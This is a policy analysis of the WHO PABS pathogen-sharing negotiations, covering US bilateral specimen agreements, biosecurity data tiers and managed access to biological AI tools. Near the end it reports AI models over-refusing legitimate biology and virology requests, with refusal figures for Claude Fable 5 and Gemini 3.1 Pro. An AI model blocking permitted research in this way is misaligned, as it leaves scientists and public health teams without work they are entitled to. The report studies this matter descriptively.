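The industry supports the production share in principle. IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument at the sixth resumed meeting* (2026) says that its members' offers to set products aside "have been reflected in the Pandemic Agreement". IFPMA opposes most of the rest, including compulsory payments and making access to pathogens depend on contracts.

IFPMA's *Statement on PABS Instrument at the seventh meeting* (2026) argues that few companies are developing products against emerging diseases and that compulsory payments would drive some of them away. This is plausible for diseases such as Ebola, which offer little profit. It is a less convincing argument against all payments, because companies have paid into the PIP fund for years and still make influenza vaccine. Charging companies only above a certain level of sales would spare the commercially weakest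 projects.

The same statement says that the main bottlenecks have "consistently" been financing, regulation and delivery, "not supply". That fits parts of the COVID-19 and mpox responses, when some countries had doses they struggled to deliver or lacked the approvals to use them, but not early 2021, when many poor countries had almost no vaccine to deliver.

To encourage companies to sign, the March draft would exempt those that comply with their PABS contracts from other benefit-sharing demands on the same matters. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty on genetic resources, each government can now set its own terms for access to a virus, so a company may have to negotiate with several governments. One contract with WHO would be simpler if governments respected the exemption.

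### If companies can get the pathogen elsewhere

The health agreements that the United States is signing outside WHO could give companies another source of pathogens, and so less reason to sign a PABS contract. More than 30 countries have signed since December 2025, for a total of $20 billion, according to *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. Much of the money is for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis.

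The duty to share pathogens under U.S. bilateral health agreements usually belongs in a separate specimen sharing agreement, so not every health agreement contains it. The U.S. Government's *Model Specimen Sharing Agreement* (2025) covers samples, sequencing data and "any other associated data" on new diseases with epidemic or pandemic potential. The U.S. Government's *Template MoU AFGHS Guidance* requires American officials negotiating the aid to obtain a commitment to sign a specimen sharing agreement. Health Policy Watch's *Former DOGE Official Driving US Bilateral Health Agreements With African Countries* describes the offer as five years of limited aid in exchange for 25 years of access to pathogen data.

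In *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen examined seven signed specimen sharing agreements, six of which the State Department had published. It found that governments had won only minimal changes to the template's weak text on benefits. The US government may also pass samples to industry partners of its choosing, so an American company could obtain a virus without entering the PABS system.

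Other governments have committed to less, or their commitments are harder to see. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) reviewed the main health agreements with seven African countries. Two of these agreements became public only through leaks. Nigeria's agreement refers to a future specimen agreement in an undisclosed appendix, according to JURIST's *HRW*, a news report on the review. Kenya's provides for the right to enter into one. Kenyan officials told Jerving that they had refused to sign a specimen agreement and would share data on request if regulators approved (*Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*, 2025).

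Zimbabwe turned down the US aid in February 2026. Its government spokesman said the United States had asked for biological resources and data without guaranteeing access to the resulting vaccines or treatments. Ghana also refused the aid in April, reportedly over demands for its citizens' health records.

South Centre's *The US Bilateral Specimen Sharing Agreement in the Proposed PEPFAR MOUs* (2025) finds that the American template does not explicitly forbid countries from also sharing with WHO, but argues that it in effect puts the United States first. A country could therefore probably sign the American agreement and still take part in the WHO system under the EU's Hybrid Model. Doing both would be harder under the Africa Group's Federated Model, which bars sharing sequences outside the system. The Africa Group's members would gain the most bargaining power if they all kept to that rule,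 but each has a reason to accept American aid in the meantime.

### Enforcing the obligations at the point of sale

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) would largely avoid the problem by attaching the obligation to the sale of products instead of access to sequences. Under the text that Love drafted for KEI, each state would require any manufacturer that wanted to register or sell a product against the pandemic pathogen to show a binding agreement with WHO. This requirement would apply regardless of whose sequence the company had used. It would cover only the product's use against that pathogen, so the company could still sell the same drug for other diseases. In a PHEIC, a looser version would give WHO options to obtain supplies instead of a fixed share.

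Love's main argument is that a company can find another source for a virus but not another European market. The approach would also let scientists combine pathogen data with clinical and other data without tracking every sequence. If a company designs a product with an AI model trained on millions of sequences, it may be impossible to show that any one sequence contributed.

In the earlier example, a company that downloaded Country B's copy of the genome would owe nothing under a PABS contract it had never signed. Under KEI's rule, the company would need a contract with WHO before selling its vaccine in any state that applied the rule. WHO could then claim the 20 million doses a month.

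But that depends on governments carrying out the threat. In a pandemic, a health minister would have to deny the country's own people an effective vaccine because its maker had not signed with WHO. Few ministers would do so, and companies know it. Love accepts that states and manufacturers could ignore the obligation, but says this is true of any PABS system, and that the pressure to comply would grow if enough countries applied the rule and donors bought only from companies that complied. Governments could also strengthen the rule by requiring companies to sign before an emergency, for instance as a condition for public research money or advance purchase contracts.

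The rule's effectiveness would also depend on the size of the markets that apply it. If only small, poor countries applied it, a company could choose not to sell there, and their patients would lose most. The rule would be far more effective if the EU applied it, but the EU would have to accept a duty to police its own market. Love says that opposition has come from countries that do not want to enforce the allocations or doubt that others will.

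KEI's text also deals mainly with products. It would not by itself produce annual payments or credit for the laboratory that found the virus, and a country could receive vaccines without having shared anything. It therefore works better alongside PABS contracts than in place of them, and Love says it leaves room for registration and identifiers. The South Centre, which wants much stricter control of access, similarly wants states to ensure that commercial users in their jurisdiction accept the terms, and to enforce those terms. Both proposals would require governments in the countries where the companies operate or sell to pass their own laws, which the March draft does not call for.

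## How controls on pathogen data and AI tools affect outbreak response

The demand for user registration also comes from people who worry about what AI could learn from pathogen data. A biological AI model learns patterns from data such as genomes or proteins and uses them to predict or design biological features. A model that predicts how a mutation changes a virus can help vaccine designers, but it might also be useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

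These models' abilities depend heavily on their training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which developers left viral data out of training and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of those tasks are useful in an outbreak, such as estimating the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people. This early evidence suggests that withholding data hampers public health work, though it may also improve security.

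### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), which would apply only to newly created data. The scale is unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | Data it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Open to anyone |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, humans, plants or fungi | Managed access, with usage logs and download limits |
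| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | Only for users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Only for approved uses, with secure computing |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Only for users who pass screening beforehand, with secure computing |

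Secure computing here means a "trusted research environment", where researchers send their code to the data and only checked results leave. The Africa Group's Federated Model works in much the same way but applies to every sequence, so it would keep a plain viral genome under tighter control than Bloomfield and colleagues propose for security reasons.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a companion article in *Science*, describes its target as "a narrow set of pathogen data". The set is narrow compared with all biological data, but not compared with the data an outbreak laboratory uses. Every new influenza, Ebola or coronavirus genome would fall into BDL-1, while bacterial genomes would stay open. Users would presumably need an account to access BDL-1 data, as they do at GISAID, so GenBank's anonymous downloads would not qualify.

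The limits exclude existing data, so the millions of coronavirus genomes already online would stay there. A newly discovered virus would have no existing open data, and new viruses are a main reason for having a PABS system.

The levels could also change. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are more sensitive than its plain sequence. They accept that the scale would need revising if models could learn enough from sequences alone. Plain genomes might then move to a stricter level, after states had already agreed on how to share them.

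Bloomfield and colleagues propose that the US Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board, whose rules would bind privately funded scientists too. Researchers would have guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, because committees that control access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide. They add that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

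### Would the levels have slowed the response in January 2020?

Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic asks how this exception would have worked at the start of the pandemic.

When the first genome appeared on 11 January 2020, China had reported 41 cases and one death, and had not yet confirmed that the virus spread between people. Moderna finalised its vaccine design two days later. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 30 January and described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. A panel that waited for the emergency declaration would have kept the restrictions in place for 19 days, and a panel that waited for WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic would have kept them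 for 60.

Restricted data may still be available, though. The genome would have been BDL-1, so a user with an account could probably have downloaded it the same day. Chinese laboratories released other early genomes through GISAID, which required registration. The delay would mainly have affected people without an account, and its length would have depended on how quickly someone approved them.

The exception would have mattered more for laboratory measurements. Within weeks, scientists were studying how the virus's spike protein attaches to human cells, which was useful for designing vaccines and antibody treatments. The Virginia academic thinks much of this work could have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4. Each use might then have needed approval from a committee that had never handled an emergency.

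One option is to lift the restrictions automatically once a government reports a pathogen under the PABS system. No panel would have to meet, but almost every new viral sequence in the system would be exempt, so BDL-1 would have little effect there. Lifting restrictions is also hard to reverse, because users keep their copies after the outbreak ends. Officials would have to weigh a delay of days or weeks against an effectively permanent release, at the point when they know least about the virus.

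### The security case for identifying users

The proposal for data levels appeared at about the same time as *Biosecurity Issues in the PABS Negotiations* (2026), an open letter dated 10 February that put a demand about the PABS talks to WHO's member states. Five scientific organisations, four academics and 15 civil society groups, including Third World Network, signed the letter, although Third World Network's *WHO* (2026) attributes it to "more than two dozen scientific organizations and leading researchers".

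The signatories want the Annex to require that everyone who receives samples or sequences be identified and bound by contract to minimum safety and security duties. Users would have to report laboratory accidents and digital break-ins, and tell WHO about research that makes a pathogen more dangerous. Laboratories and databases would keep access logs and be accountable to WHO's member states. The signatories also ask for a system to track samples and sequences.

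The March draft's biosecurity provisions mostly require states and users to follow the laws that already apply to them. The signatories object that national safeguards are uneven and that relying on them allows "arbitrary or politically motivated restrictions on legitimate science".

The letter has stronger evidence of weak database security than of what registration would achieve. It quotes a 2019 review by Vinatzer and colleagues, which found that none of the genome databases it covered required two-factor authentication. But a login gives a database a name, and the database needs further checks to establish whether the name is real and the purpose legitimate. The letter calls for verified identities, which goes well beyond the click-wrap terms that delegations were discussing in July. New rules for the PABS system would also not affect sequences already in open archives.

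### One login page, two purposes

Campaigners for equity and campaigners for security could use the same login page, because both want users to identify themselves, accept binding terms and have their access recorded. They disagree about what should happen after users log in.

WHO wants commercial users to join the benefit-sharing system because their contracts provide vaccines and money. A large drug company would be the most valuable user. A student at a small private college would owe almost nothing, so there would be little reason to examine the application closely. A security check would probably scrutinize the student more than the company, because the company could easily prove who it was and what it was doing, while the student might fail for lack of paperwork.

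They also differ over who should control access. Under the EU's Hybrid Model, the country that provides a sequence chooses the conditions of access, while the letter's signatories want databases to be accountable to all of WHO's member states. Bloomfield and colleagues would start with a national board in the United States. If such a board governed the database holding Country A's sequence, foreign officials could refuse access to scientists in Country A's neighbours. The March draft would not clearly prevent this, because it requires all participants to handle sequences in line with applicable national biosecurity law.

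Developing countries could therefore win the registration they want but lose control over who is admitted. The Annex could reduce that risk by separating registration from decisions about admission. Anyone who accepted the terms would get plain sequences at once, and any refusal would require a stated security reason and a quick appeal. This would not satisfy people who want every user verified before the first download, but it would work better in an outbreak because users would not have to wait for verification.

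### Managed access to AI tools

Similar checks are spreading to the AI tools that scientists use to analyse sequences. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework sorts tools into four risk levels. An example at the lowest level is a model that predicts whether proteins will interact. The highest level includes models trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data.

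The checks are lighter if the tool stays on the developer's servers and users access it through an application programming interface (API), because the developer can then monitor use.

| Risk of the tool | Who may download it | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| Medium | Users who also prove their identity and their link to science | Identifiable users with a relevant affiliation |
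| High | Users who also document a specific project | Users who also prove their identity and their link to science |

A virologist at a new provincial laboratory who uses a personal email address and has published nothing could use low-risk tools through an API without any check. For a medium-risk tool, the virologist would have to show an affiliation, and the developer might look for a laboratory website. Using a high-risk tool through an API might also require a video call or government identification, and some sign of belonging to the scientific community, such as publications or conference talks. Downloading that tool could require grant documents, evidence of institutional oversight and a colleague who can confirm the project. A laboratory that runs on a ministry's general budget may have no grant documents.

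Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy are often biased against newer and poorer institutions, "particularly in the Global South". They would let developers accept a "reasonable explanation" in place of some credentials, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to judge legitimacy instead of an automated check. Human review is fairer to a virologist at one of these institutions, but it is slower and costs money that small developers may not have.

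API access could still help many laboratories by letting them run a large model without powerful computers or much programming skill, though they would need a reliable internet connection. Academic developers have less reason to offer API access. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that promotion committees reward scientists for releasing software openly, and that somebody has to pay to keep a hosted service running.

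The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to apply tiered access to its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. This AI platform is meant to connect the stages of vaccine development, from surveillance data to the application for approval. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, promise "clear, objective criteria" set in advance. At a workshop that CEPI and WHO's Africa office held in Nairobi in March 2026, participants said that decisions about trusted users should depend on context and have representative, transparent oversight. These aims conflict because fixed criteria are quick to apply but tend to favour people with standard credentials. CEPI has not yet had to choose between them because it has only begun to build the platform.

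There is little direct evidence of how these controls affect scientists in low- and middle-income countries. Carter and Butchello drew on interviews and a workshop with experts, and CEPI drew on meetings. The two documents are not independent, because Sarah Carter worked on both and the funder Sentinel Bio supports both. Neither gives figures on how many applicants from poorer countries a platform turned away, or how long the rest waited. The concern is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how large the problem is.

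### What the AI companies allow

General-purpose AI models now help with biology, and their developers set the terms of access themselves. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is for organisations, not individuals. Applicants need a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that matches their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks whether they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person who oversees access. Public health work and genomics are among the permitted uses, but OpenAI can suspend access "in its sole discretion". Customers must cover certain legal costs if someone misuses their access, unless they are government bodies that cannot lawfully agree to this.

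OpenAI restricts its most capable life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible institutions, according to OpenAI's *Request access*. Public health teams can apply to use it free of charge for defensive work under OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*. The company concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

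Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to its model Claude Fable 5 at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 7 August, describes an update that cut these blocks by about 85%. Fable 5 still passed virology requests to a less capable model, and Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company has since introduced a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Google DeepMind (2026) offers "trusted partners" models and agents for preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks.

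These rules can change between outbreaks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested how AI models respond to biology questions of differing risk. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% within about three months. It also reports that models wrongly refuse mainly borderline questions, not biology questions in general. A laboratory that relies on one company's model would still be wise to have a second method ready.

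### Finding the right sequences

Even with full access, an AI system can retrieve the wrong data. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (Nasri, Gurev and colleagues, 2026) measures this with VirBench, a test of 120 queries. For each query, a system must count the viral sequences in a US government portal that meet certain conditions, for instance Lassa virus sequences collected in Africa between 2020 and 2025. Each system tried every query three times, and only the exact number counted as correct.

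GPT-5.5 did best, with an average accuracy of 91.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, with 16.9%. Wrong answers often looked plausible. Some systems stopped partway through a long download, so an epidemiologist who relied on them could miss part of an outbreak without noticing.

Nasri and colleagues then told the systems to use their free program gget virus, which turns a request into a reproducible database search. Every system reached at least 90%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 92.8%, slightly above GPT-5.5's score without the program. For this task, a laboratory without access to the strongest model could make up most of the difference with free software.

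The study is less informative about the effect of safeguards. Nasri and colleagues write that Claude Sonnet 4 was the latest public Anthropic model they could use, because of biosafety restrictions on newer ones. Yet they report a score of 83.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which is newer. The remark may be left over from an earlier version of the study. As it stands, it does not show that restrictions block routine retrieval. One of the authors works at Anthropic, so a correction should be easy to obtain.

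Database rules could matter more because the program relies on the open archives and sometimes has to search very large collections, including more than nine million SARS-CoV-2 records. If PABS sequences required registration, the program would need a way to log in for each user. Under the Federated Model, it could not download sequences, so every node would have to run the search itself.

### Would an AI company owe anything?

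The IGWG Bureau's March draft does not mention AI. It is therefore open to interpretation whether the draft would bind an AI company, such as one that downloads Country A's sequence along with thousands of others, trains a biological AI model on them and sells access to it.

On the most natural reading of the draft, the company would owe an annual payment and at least one further benefit, but no share of production, because the class of other commercial users includes developers that make no vaccines, treatments or tests. Giving laboratories in developing countries free use of the model might count as research cooperation or technology transfer, but the company could choose a different benefit.

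The company could contest this reading by denying that training a model counts as "utilizing" a sequence, a term the draft does not define. The draft also covers only pandemic-related uses, while a general biological model might serve cancer research or agriculture too. A separate clause places uses beyond the system's scope under other access and benefit-sharing law, so the company might be in breach of its PABS terms, or it might face the separate laws of each country that provided a sequence.

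The obligation becomes weaker further down the chain. A drug company that designs a vaccine with the model may never handle Country A's sequence. If it had already signed a PABS contract, it would still owe its share of production in a pandemic emergency, but if not, it could argue that it used a model and not a sequence. A university that trained the model and released it for free would have only the light duties of a non-commercial user, and the draft has no rule for companies that then build on the model.

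The developing countries' proposed charge of up to 1.5% of revenue would apply more widely, because it covers services that rely on shared sequences. A company that earned $20 million a year from an AI model would owe up to $300,000 if all of that revenue counted. But the company could argue that it should owe less because PABS sequences were a tiny part of its training data. A fixed fee based on the company's size would avoid that argument. Negotiators would also need to state in the Annex that training a model counts as using a sequence, so that the company could not deny being a user.
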